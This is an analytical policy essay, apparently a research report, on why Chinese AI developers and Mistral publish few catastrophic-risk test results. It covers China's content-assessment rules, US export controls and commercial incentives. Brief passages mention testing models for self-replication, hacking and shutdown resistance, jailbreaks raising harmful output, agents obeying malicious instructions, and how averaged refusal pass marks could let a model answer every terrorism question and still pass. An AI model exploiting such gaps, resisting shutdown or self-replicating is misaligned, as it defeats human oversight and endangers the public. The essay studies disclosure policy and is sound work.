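Mistral's documents for Large 3 show that a developer can stay silent about catastrophic risk for reasons that aren't specific to China. Mistral faces neither China's content rules nor much danger from the Entity List, yet it published no more dangerous-capability results than DeepSeek did. Commercial incentives, doubts about the risk and limited resources can affect both companies. Mistral's leaders play the danger down, and its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that its computing cluster was "a fraction of what all the competitors use".

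One case can't show how often these shared causes lead to silence. Suppose that under one theory they silence 80% of developers trying to catch up with the leaders, and that under a rival theory they silence only 40%, with Chinese conditions accounting for much of the rest of the silence in China. Mistral's silence is twice as likely under the first theory (0.8 / 0.4 = 2), so it is modest evidence for that theory. But the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi published extensive safety tests with its open K2-Horizon models. If it counts as a developer that reports, the two cases together have a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the first theory and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under the second, which slightly favours the second. The institute may not belong in the comparison, though, because a research institute doesn't depend on selling models as Mistral does.

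Developers in different countries may also say nothing about catastrophic risk for different reasons. Mistral may say nothing because its leaders think the danger is exaggerated, while DeepSeek may say nothing because its regulator asks about other things. A single company may also have several reasons, each sufficient on its own. If Chinese rules and commercial interests both discourage DeepSeek from disclosing more, changing the rules might have no visible effect, even if they had mattered, because the commercial reason would remain.

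Europe's rules cover pathogens and loss of control, but Mistral still released Large 3 without any public results on either. Extending Beijing's rules to cover those risks as fully as they cover content therefore looks less likely to make Chinese developers publish their results. A regulator that collects reports in private may get developers to test more, but the public will learn little unless the rules also require developers to publish.

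## Do China's rules explain the focus on content?

Before a company can offer a general chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. Nearly everything in the assessment concerns content. Regulation is therefore the obvious explanation for what Chinese developers test, though it explains less well what they publish.

### From training data to filing number

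The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public generative AI services, issued the basic rules with six other agencies in July 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model.

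Article 4 lists what providers must keep out of the output, such as incitement to subvert the state, ethnic hatred, obscenity, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a description that easily fits a general chatbot, must also carry out the security assessment and file their algorithms.

The Interim Measures don't explain how to run the assessment. TC260 did so in February 2024 in TC260-003, the document with the 95% refusal test. A national standard that built on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), as the standard is titled, keeps the 31 risks and the refusal thresholds and describes what an assessor should check at each step. It is formally only recommended,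 but it supports the filing process, so developers have a strong reason to follow it.

The developer starts by sampling each source of training data before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters all the remaining data. An assessor who reads at least 4,000 items by hand should find at least 96% of them acceptable.

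Next come three tests of the model's answers.

| What the test measures | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

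Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting separatism or harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information. The questions that a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that refuses all political questions will fail.

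The standard's list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons, hacking or loss of control. Catch-all entries, such as harm to another person's physical health, could cover some questions about poisons. The standard also requires developers to audit their code and look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. These checks protect the model from attackers but don't measure how much it could help someone carry out an attack.

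The pass marks are also averages over many risks, which suits some dangers better than others. Promotion of terrorism is one of the 17 risks in the refusal test, and the bank needs only 20 questions about it. If the bank has 500 questions, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of those:

300 × 20/500 = 12

A model that answered all 12 and refused the other 288 would score 96% and pass. An average is reasonable for insults, because one more insult does little extra harm, but a single complete answer about a weapon could be enough to cause a disaster.

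Once the service passes, the developer files it through the local cyberspace office. A company that only calls a model someone else has filed can instead register its application through a separate local procedure. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on recent filings, gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. Live applications must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. The notice contains no test scores.

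Apple has added a page to App Store Connect where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Under the standard, the provider should also employ monitoring staff after launch, update its question banks every month and repeat the assessment after an important upgrade.

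### Developers who only release weights

Most of these duties don't apply to a developer that only uploads weights. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI but haven't offered it as a service to the mainland public. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* that the rules focus on service providers and exempt both scientific research and the open-sourcing of models.

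Two of the article's authors work for open model developers, Fu Hongyu at Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing at DeepSeek. The article mentions "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and urges developers to be more transparent about the safety of their most advanced systems. At least one person at DeepSeek had therefore publicly supported more disclosure than the company provided in its later V4 report, which has no safety section.

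A developer such as DeepSeek also runs a chatbot and an API, and has to file those, but it doesn't need a separate filing for the weights. Anyone else who downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot becomes a provider, with a provider's duties. The rules are therefore weakest at the point where a developer gives up control of its model. A speaker quoted by Fudan University defends this division of duties on practical grounds, saying that it is difficult to connect later problems to the developer of an open model. The speaker adds that building "safety valves" into such models remains hard.

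Newer rules on ethics apply earlier, during research and development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) has a full translation of these measures, which the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued in spring 2026. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up a committee to review it, even if they never launch a chatbot. The committee considers, among other things, whether users can control and intervene in the system and whether it copes with extreme situations. These criteria come closer to addressing loss of control than anything in the content standard. But the measures don't require any particular test or a public report, and a committee could approve a model without anyone checking whether it resists shutdown.

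### No trigger for dangerous capabilities

The CAC was still filing services under the Interim Measures in November 2026, so the 2023 framework remains in place, and changes since late 2025 have mostly added to it. The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 has an article on AI, but AI Safety in China found that it creates no new obligations for developers. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*.

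None of these rules sets a training compute threshold, as the EU does, and none requires extra tests for models that could help someone build a weapon. Whether a provider must file depends on how its service could affect the public.

The ethics measures do contain a kind of capability trigger. Outside experts must re-examine three types of project:

- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
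- models that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks

A very capable language model would probably fall under the second type because of its influence on opinion, regardless of what it knows about pathogens. Article 26 then lets developers skip the re-examination if a filing process already covers ethics, so a chatbot could end up back under the content assessment.

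A draft from July 2026 may eventually change this. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) summarises a planned overhaul of the rules for internet services, with a new section on AI. One aim is to strengthen the response to "larger" AI safety risks. The summary doesn't define these risks, and the proposed changes impose no duties while they are still in draft.

Researchers who want binding rules on catastrophic risk describe the same gap. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues found in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026) that existing measures mainly target content and security harms. They recommend that regulators require catastrophic-risk evaluations. TC260's non-binding risk framework names weapons and loss of control but doesn't require these evaluations. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan said in an interview quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches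 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that China's rules for the most advanced models rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. The rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

### Why developers would test what the regulator checks

These rules give developers good reasons to concentrate on content. A company can't legally launch its chatbot without the content assessment, but no rule requires a pathogen test. The standard also specifies how many questions to write and what score to aim for. For pathogens, a developer would have to design the test, find biologists and decide for itself what result was too dangerous.

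DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, four of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count, helped draft the standard. Their staff know its 31 categories well and may have come to regard them as the definition of a safe model.

Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a compliance obligation, which fits this picture. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Graylin's contacts said that developers already found the existing rules burdensome. They also said that laboratories paid little attention to chemical and biological misuse, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. This is useful evidence about attitudes, but it comes from unnamed people at a single event. Several also argued that the United States should make more computing power available if it cared about safety, which gave them a reason to present safety work as a burden.

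Outside tests also show signs of the rules' influence. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom tested models on a benchmark based on the official risk categories. DeepSeek's R1 refused 94% of the questions that touched on socialist core values but only 32% of those on discrimination. The older V3 refused 86% and 24%. Models from other Chinese developers showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

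That would make sense if developers trained hardest on what the authorities care about most. The discrimination questions may also have been subtler. The researchers classed none of R1's answers as harmful, even when it didn't refuse, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean the model produced abuse.

The content tests don't seem demanding enough to crowd out everything else. For a text model, assessors have to read at least 4,000 training items, 1,000 answers from the first test and 600 from the two refusal tests. If each takes two minutes, the total is:

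5,600 × 2 / 60 ≈ 187 hours

That is about five weeks' work for one person. It will take much longer to write 3,000 questions, filter the training data, retrain a model until it passes, and monitor a service with millions of users. But a company of Alibaba's size could do all this and also run a pathogen test. If the rules displace other tests, it is probably because companies consider testing finished once they meet the rules, not because they run out of staff.

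At least one developer seems to have done more testing than the rules require. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek tested its models for offensive hacking and for self-replication, the ability to copy themselves to other machines. DeepSeek didn't publish the results. If the reports are right, the content rules can't explain why DeepSeek's technical reports leave these risks out, because the company tested for them without being required to.

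### Why the content results stay private

Each of the 1,245 filed services needed an assessment, and those that followed the standard should have met its pass marks. Yet SemiAnalysis found a published safety result of any kind for only 3.6% of releases. Failing scores therefore can't be the main reason developers withhold their assessment results.

Part of the gap exists because an assessment covers a service, and many released models are never offered as one. But the pass mark for generated content applies to the model's own output, before any separate filter changes it. If a developer serves the same model it releases openly, the assessment result is directly relevant to people who download the weights.

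Confidentiality is also an incomplete explanation. Outsiders can't read the assessments in the filings, and Article 19 of the Interim Measures forbids the organizations and people who take part in those assessments from leaking commercial secrets. But the article protects the developer's information and doesn't stop the developer from publishing its own refusal rate. The China Unicom researchers also published results for DeepSeek's models by name.

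A better explanation is that filing makes publishing safety results seem unnecessary. Chinese customers can already see from the filing number that a service passed review, and every filed competitor has a number too, so reporting a score of 96% would add little. The developer has also explained its safety work to the office that can block the launch, so it may see the technical report as a document for engineers.

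The scores are also hard to compare, because developers can write their own question banks. None of the 14 models in China Unicom's refusal test refused more than 78% of the questions. This suggests that a score depends heavily on who writes the questions, though it doesn't show that any of the models failed an assessment, because China Unicom's benchmark isn't the official test. A developer that published a score of 96% might prompt an outsider to publish a much lower one.

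This account explains why a developer might say nothing about content in its technical report, but it is less convincing when the report is meant for readers abroad. Chinese developers write many of their technical reports in English for such readers. Someone in Brazil who downloads the weights has probably never heard of a Chinese filing number and can't see what the assessor saw.

### What the rules can explain

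Suppose that developers test 80% of their models for content risks and 10% for dangerous capabilities, and publish 5% of the results in both cases:

- content: 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%
- dangerous capabilities: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%

Published content results would then outnumber the others by eight to one, entirely because developers tested for content more often. But both kinds of result would be rare because developers would publish only 5% of their results, a rate the rules don't set. If regulators added pathogens to the standard and testing for them rose to 80%, developers would still publish results for only 4% of models.

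Defenders of the regulatory explanation can reply that the rules shape safety teams even when developers publish nothing. A company has to employ annotators and monitoring staff who understand the official categories. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, and the standard describes software classifiers that cover all 31 risks. After a few years, the safety staff are content specialists with tools for detecting forbidden text. No one is clearly responsible for questions about pathogen tests, and when the team writes about safety, it will probably write about refusals.

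This explanation is plausible, and China Unicom's use of the official categories supports the part about vocabulary. But it would only explain why a safety section concentrates on content, and most reports have no such section. Supporting it would also require evidence from inside the companies, such as job descriptions or safety team budgets, because outsiders can't distinguish a team of content specialists from a team with no interest in publishing. The reported DeepSeek tests count somewhat against the explanation, since they suggest that at least one company could look beyond the 31 risks when it wanted to.

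### CAICT's anonymous results

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has tested models for a risk that the content standard barely covers. In July 2025 it released safety results for 15 code-writing models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note that one of CAICT's concerns was how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. If the attacks are serious enough, that concern is as much about catastrophic misuse as about content.

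CAICT rated one model as "controllable" risk (its safest tier), three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding reported in his newsletter, ChinAI, that most of the results didn't name the model. One exception was CAICT and Ant Group's test of DeepSeek's R1, in which 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT also reported that attempts to manipulate a reasoning model had increased its rate of harmful output by 200%, but described the model only as a domestic one from 2025.

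The totals show very little about any one company. Only four models were in the two safer tiers, so at least five of the nine Qwen models were medium or high risk. The two DeepSeek models could both have been in the safer tiers or both have been high risk, and Zhipu's four are just as uncertain. A business choosing between these models for its programmers couldn't use the results to avoid the two worst.

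CAICT's other work was more conventional. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes hallucination tests in which all 15 models had error rates above 10%. Ding at first concluded that CAICT's programme had narrowed since April 2024, when it included questions about a model's desire for power, but withdrew that judgement after finding the detailed tests of code models.

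CAICT tested the 15 code models for a serious risk, but a count limited to named models would omit most of the results. These results are weak evidence of the developers' own habits, because CAICT organised and reported the tests. CAICT relies on companies to take part, so it may have had to keep them anonymous to get their cooperation, though it has promised to publicise the results of its 2026 round. The filing rules didn't require anonymity or prevent the developer of the one model in the safest tier from identifying itself.

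## Does fear of export controls keep developers silent about dangerous capabilities?

Chinese developers also have to consider how the US government might react. The Commerce Department decides which foreign companies may buy advanced American chips. If a developer published evidence that its model helps people make weapons or break into networks, policymakers in Washington could cite it as a reason to tighten chip controls, add the developer to the Entity List or restrict the use of its models in the United States. A cautious developer might leave the result out, or never run the test.

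### What a developer could lose

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has expanded its controls on advanced chips intermittently since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, closes a gap that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

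The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Mistral used five times as many, of a newer type, to train Large 4. Data centres that already exceed the threshold for Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

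Chinese developers have much to lose from tighter export controls. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that these developers still train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they reach through partners abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, would increase America's lead in computing power over China in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Developers also depend increasingly on foreign customers, since Chinese users pay little for text models. At the Shanghai conference, export controls and the Entity List were the main grievance, and the goodwill gesture people most often requested was removal from American lists.

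Fear could silence a developer even if sanctions were unlikely:

expected cost of publishing = increase in the chance of sanctions × cost of sanctions

DeepSeek's revenue is approaching $500 million a year, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. If sanctions would cost it a year's revenue, and publishing an alarming result would raise the chance of sanctions by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost of publishing would be 0.001 × $500 million, or $500,000. That would be enough reason for a company to stay silent if it expected no benefit from publishing.

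This worry has an American precedent. Anthropic itself drew attention to the hacking ability of its Mythos model. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the model's potential for havoc then led the White House to create what amounts to a licensing regime for the most advanced models. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that governments respond to evidence of danger with restrictions.

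### How Washington uses evidence about Chinese models

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes one of the most detailed cases against Chinese models. It draws on public benchmarks, developers' documents, threat reports and accounts of how people use the models. Remler, who formerly led AI policy work in a State Department office, argues that the most effective policies reduce China's overall capacity to develop and use AI. The report's six recommendations mostly concern testing and information sharing, but in response to the threats Remler also calls for tighter export controls, investment limits and action under a Commerce Department programme that can restrict foreign technology in the US market.

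| Evidence | Who produced it | What Remler concludes |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 scored 56.2% and Kimi K2.5 50.8% on a test of coding agents | A public benchmark | The models are already useful to China's military |
| DeepSeek's R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6% | A public benchmark | The model can troubleshoot laboratory work better than trained virologists |
| DeepSeek agents followed malicious instructions 12 times as often as American ones | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The models remain vulnerable even on a user's own machines |
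| MiniMax said its M2.7 model handled 30–50% of the work of developing it | The developer | Chinese companies will probably automate their research, as American ones do |
| Technical papers mention no tests for biological risks | The developers, by omission | Developers have done nothing about the danger |

US officials have therefore already used developers' own documents against them, citing their boasts and omissions. Remler cites no case in which a Chinese developer reported a capability as dangerous. Such reports are so rare that their absence from Remler's account doesn't show how officials would treat one.

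The last row of the table suggests that silence can be risky. A published pathogen test might have given Remler an alarming number, but the lack of one supported a charge of negligence. Improved safety scores can also draw suspicion. On one set of harmful biology questions, the refusal rate of Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98% to 6% between releases, and that of ByteDance's Doubao models fell from 96% to 7%. Both rates later recovered. Remler infers that developers fix safety problems to match public benchmarks, but a developer responding to outside criticism would behave the same way.

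The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, doesn't need developers to disclose what their models do either. According to Remler, it ran DeepSeek and Moonshot models on its own machines and asked them 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. In Chinese, answers from DeepSeek's original R1 reflected Communist Party talking points 9.3% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the version released four months later. The two American baseline models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%.

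The alarming claims about Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also came from outsiders. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that security researchers rated the model equal to Mythos at finding some kinds of software flaw, and predicts that this will add to the pressure on the White House. A developer that releases a model's weights can keep its own findings private, but it can't stop others from running the same tests.

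In Congress, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party bases its case for export controls on China's weakness. It says China's chipmaking equipment has left the country with weaker chips, dependence on foreign cloud services and lagging models, and complains that the United States hasn't made full use of this dependency. Remler likewise cites Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, as evidence that the controls work. Tang said in early 2026 that the gap with American models might be widening.

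Advocates of tighter export controls can use evidence that Chinese models are strong or evidence that they are weak. Transformer argued in July 2026 that Kimi K3 probably lacked dangerous hacking skills, since Moonshot itself placed the model below the frontier, and that releasing its weights posed few risks. The same article still recommended tougher chip controls, so Moonshot's modest assessment had helped the case for releasing the weights but had not made its chip supply any safer.

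### What has led to sanctions

The argument would be more convincing if evidence about a model's dangers had led to sanctions against its developer. Z.ai is the only major model developer whose listing Remler discusses, and the reason given is its close ties to the Chinese government. Remler also complains that the United States has taken no action against any Chinese AI developer since then, despite mounting evidence of DeepSeek's links to the military.

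The November 2026 rule had a different trigger. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that, according to Rhodium Group, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, and mentions no finding about a Chinese model. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

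Developers may still fear something that hasn't happened yet, but how much silence could achieve depends on the kind of control. The November rule applies to customers headquartered in China, regardless of what their models can do or what they publish. If a developer stayed silent to prevent such a rule, its competitors would benefit too, and the effort would fail if one of them spoke up. A developer has a much stronger private reason to avoid being put on the Entity List itself, but evidence linking such listings to safety findings is missing.

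No developer is known to have said that it withheld a dangerous result, or skipped a test, because of export controls. Graylin and colleagues' contacts talked at length about the Entity List, and several said that a shortage of chips encourages laboratories to cut corners on safety, but none is reported as saying that fear of sanctions affects what they publish. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a company worried about US restrictions would be unlikely to tell an American visitor that it had hidden a weapons result.

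### What fear of controls predicts

If fear of export controls keeps developers silent, they should publish less about dangerous capabilities after the United States tightens its controls. The SemiAnalysis count can't test this, because its published totals combine all releases since 2021. Developers also publish such findings too rarely for the rate to fall much. The known exceptions weigh against the explanation, because Z.ai's hacking scores and the assessment DeepSeek commissioned both date from 2026, when Congress was considering more controls. According to Transformer, three bills on chip exports were due to go into the Senate's annual defence bill that summer.

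The November rule offers a cleaner test, since SemiAnalysis stopped counting two months before the rule took effect. But the result will be hard to interpret because the numbers are small. If the nine companies release 150 models in the following six months, they would publish about five safety results at the old rate. Even if that rate had not changed, they would publish two or fewer about one time in ten by chance.

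If fear of export controls kept developers silent, they should also withhold results on weapons and hacking more than results on harmful content. They publish very little of either, which counts against this explanation.

Fear of export controls could be one reason why developers leave political content out of their reports. American officials treat political censorship as a security problem too, as the 190 questions show. A developer that published a high refusal rate on the political parts of China's content tests would draw foreign readers' attention to its censorship. But this doesn't explain why developers also omit discrimination, fraud and jailbreaks, since they could publish separate figures on those without mentioning politics.

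If fear of export controls keeps developers silent, the companies with the most to lose should disclose the least. Moonshot has much to lose because it sells K3 abroad and has allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia, according to Graylin and colleagues. Its launch post contained no safety results. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against American designations they consider unjustified, and large firms have a lower disclosure rate than start-ups. Moonshot's omission and the large firms' lower rate are both consistent with fear of controls, although the difference in rates is weak evidence about openness.

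Fear of export controls explains DeepSeek's behavior less well. Remler's complaint about DeepSeek's military links makes it an obvious candidate for the next listing, yet the company paid outsiders to assess a model. Fear of being listed also can't explain Mistral's silence about Large 3.

A developer that fears export controls would also hide alarming results and publish reassuring ones, which might help it in Washington. Moonshot's launch post had no such result for K3, although the British test suggests that one would have been fairly reassuring. The company might have held back because reporting good news about one model would make silence about the next look suspicious. Never reporting results avoids that problem, and it could make sense for a company that expects its models to become dangerous soon. But outsiders couldn't tell such a company from one that never ran the tests.

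### Z.ai before and after its listing

Z.ai, which the US Commerce Department put on the Entity List in January 2025, has one of the fullest safety records among Chinese developers, though those records are generally thin. It publishes hacking scores, but for GLM-5 it reported nothing on pathogens or loss of control.

Z.ai's record may count against the idea that fear of export controls keeps developers silent. American sanctions have affected the company more directly than its competitors, yet it still publishes evidence of a capability that worries US officials. Alternatively, Z.ai may be open because it has already been sanctioned and has less left to fear. It has adapted to the restrictions and trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips.

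Z.ai's reports didn't change much at first after the listing, though they should have if the listing had freed the company to speak. The GLM-4 technical report, from June 2024, before the listing, gave scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as offensive language, bias and illegal activity. The GLM-4.5 report, from the summer of 2025, after the listing, used the same benchmark. Neither report covered catastrophic risk, for example by testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

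The larger change came in 2026, when Z.ai went from presenting GLM-5's hacking score as an ordinary capability to withholding GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai was on the Entity List throughout that period, so the listing can't by itself explain the change. A more likely cause is that the models became much better at hacking. By then Z.ai had also listed its shares in Hong Kong, which gave it a reason to impress investors.

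It is also doubtful that Z.ai has little left to lose. GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hundreds of models, and ChinaTechNews describes cheap Chinese models as quickly winning customers across the United States. Restrictions on use would threaten Z.ai's income from such customers. Z.ai might also hope to leave the list, since delisting was a common request in Shanghai. Huawei has accepted its listing as permanent, but there is no similar report about Z.ai. If Z.ai shares Huawei's view, it is more plausible that it has less to lose.

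One listed company is too few to show whether listing affects disclosure. If listing had no effect and the nine companies were ranked at random, Z.ai would still place in the top three a third of the time.

### Why advertise hacking and coding skills?

Several companies talk openly about capabilities that Washington considers dangerous, which would be surprising if they feared American scrutiny. ChinaTalk reports that in June 2026 Tang publicly told Elon Musk that China would have a model on a par with Mythos by the end of the year. Mythos's hacking ability had already alarmed the White House.

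Z.ai might be a special case because it is on the Entity List, but MiniMax and Moonshot are not, according to Remler's account, and both volunteered evidence that supports the case for tighter controls. MiniMax described M2.7 as its first model "deeply participating in its own evolution". Moonshot said an early version of K3 did most of its kernel optimisation work. According to Rhodium Group, AI that helps to build better AI is central to the American debate over controls, because advocates of tighter rules believe it could give the leading country a decisive advantage.

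The simplest explanation is that coding and hacking skills attract customers. *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) describes the attention GLM-5.2 won when it became the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. A developer can expect large gains from a high coding score. A good hacking score appeals to security teams that want to find flaws before criminals do, but a finding that the model helps with pathogens attracts no customers.

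This pattern is compatible with some fear of Washington. In the cost calculation above, a developer publishes a result whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. A coding score could therefore be worth publishing when a pathogen result is not, even if both carried the same risk of sanctions, because it can attract customers. The pattern shows only that fear of sanctions is weaker than the wish for customers. For results with no commercial value, even a small fear could be enough to keep a developer silent, but so could the ordinary cost of running the test.

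Developers can describe the same experiment as "our model finds software flaws" or "our model could help attackers", and they prefer the first description. But Remler treats even ordinary software engineering scores as evidence of military value, so the friendlier wording offers little protection from a determined critic. A developer can also alarm Washington without publishing anything about danger. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes how DeepSeek's R1 attracted the attention of heads of state and led people to reassess the competition between the United States and China.

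### Pressure from Beijing

Since July 2026, developers have also had reason to worry about how their own government will react. Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Graylin and colleagues say officials had earlier met large technology companies to discuss such limits, which could cover unreleased models. According to Transformer, the limits might extend to open weights. Transformer expects Chinese companies to stop releasing the weights of their best models fairly soon, because an open model with advanced hacking skills would endanger China as well.

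Under such a policy, a developer that reported a dangerous capability might give Beijing a reason to block the model's export. The loss could be large because the companies' growth depends heavily on foreign customers. If a result led Beijing to block exports and Washington to restrict use, both measures would reduce income from those customers.

Pressure from Washington would mainly discourage developers from publishing dangerous findings, while pressure from Beijing could also discourage them from testing for dangerous capabilities. A developer can keep a result from American officials by not publishing it. But Remler notes that China's rules give the authorities access to training data and model parameters, so a developer that wanted to keep a dangerous finding from Beijing would be safer never running the test.

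It is unclear how much the companies have felt this pressure. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues that the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing their weights, and described Alibaba's more restrictive approach to some models as a business decision. The leaders may not have known about the plans, officials may have disagreed among themselves, or the limits under discussion may have been narrower than the press reported. If the leaders didn't know about the plans, the plans can't have influenced what they published.

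The timing also limits how much Beijing's plans can explain. DeepSeek released V4, with no safety section in its report, before Reuters published its story. Private meetings with officials might have influenced a few companies earlier, but they can't account for a pattern that goes back to 2021. Formal export limits could even encourage testing, because officials deciding which models may leave the country would need evidence of what each one can do, and a developer with a reassuring result would have a good reason to show it to them.

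## Is there a commercial reason to say little?

A company has little commercial reason to run safety tests if its customers don't care about the results. The commercial explanation for the silence combines four separate claims:

- Customers choose open models by price and benchmark scores and don't ask for risk reports.
- A developer that has given away a model's weights can't fix a danger it reports.
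- High refusal rates on political topics would put off customers abroad.
- Developers release models too often to test each one.

An open release is partly an advertisement. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a free model can make an obscure laboratory known, although the laboratory may lose money on it. Technicians at Moonshot told the author that their research team favoured open releases, while the marketing team wanted closed models for their stronger revenue. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers were trying various ways to make money from the popularity of open models, and that it was uncertain whether these would last. A company in that position will want its technical report to attract users.

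### What customers ask for

DeepSeek's R1 had 10.9 million downloads by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It was the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, yet DeepSeek didn't publish detailed safety results until that month. Kimi K3 also did well, though its launch post included no safety results. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a closely watched leaderboard for frontend coding.

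Download figures are weak evidence about paying customers. A download is free, and a bank that rejected R1 for lacking a risk report would not appear in the figures. Customers also had few chances to choose a Chinese open model of similar quality and price that came with a full risk report, so we can't tell from their choices how much they would value one. Large customers may also get safety information privately as part of a contract.

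Even careful customers may not ask about catastrophic risk, because most of the harm would fall on other people. A company that uses K3 to write software suffers if the model deletes its files, but if a stranger uses the same weights to work on a pathogen, the company is no worse off than anyone else. Customer pressure should therefore lead developers to report on reliability and security long before it leads them to test whether their models can help someone make a pathogen. Moonshot's warning that K3 may make unexpected decisions fits this pattern, since customers would soon have noticed the problem themselves.

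Companies that distribute models could ask developers to disclose more, but a host that does so alone may lose the model to a competitor. NVIDIA distributes K3 despite the gaps in its model card, and Apple collects compliance declarations that stem from Chinese rules. These two cases suggest that distributors ask only for what the law requires, though other hosts and corporate buyers may be stricter.

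### DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*

Peer review at the journal *Nature* led DeepSeek to disclose more about R1. DeepSeek released the first version of its R1 paper in January 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in September. Scientific American describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers' comments, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about its training data and safety. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks unless developers share much of this process publicly.

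The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) contains a safety report of about 11 pages. DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 types of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the answers. They also tested R1 with and without the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service.

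| Risk | What DeepSeek tested | Unsafe answers without the filter | Unsafe answers with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content harms | The 1,120 questions | 25.2% | 8.5% |
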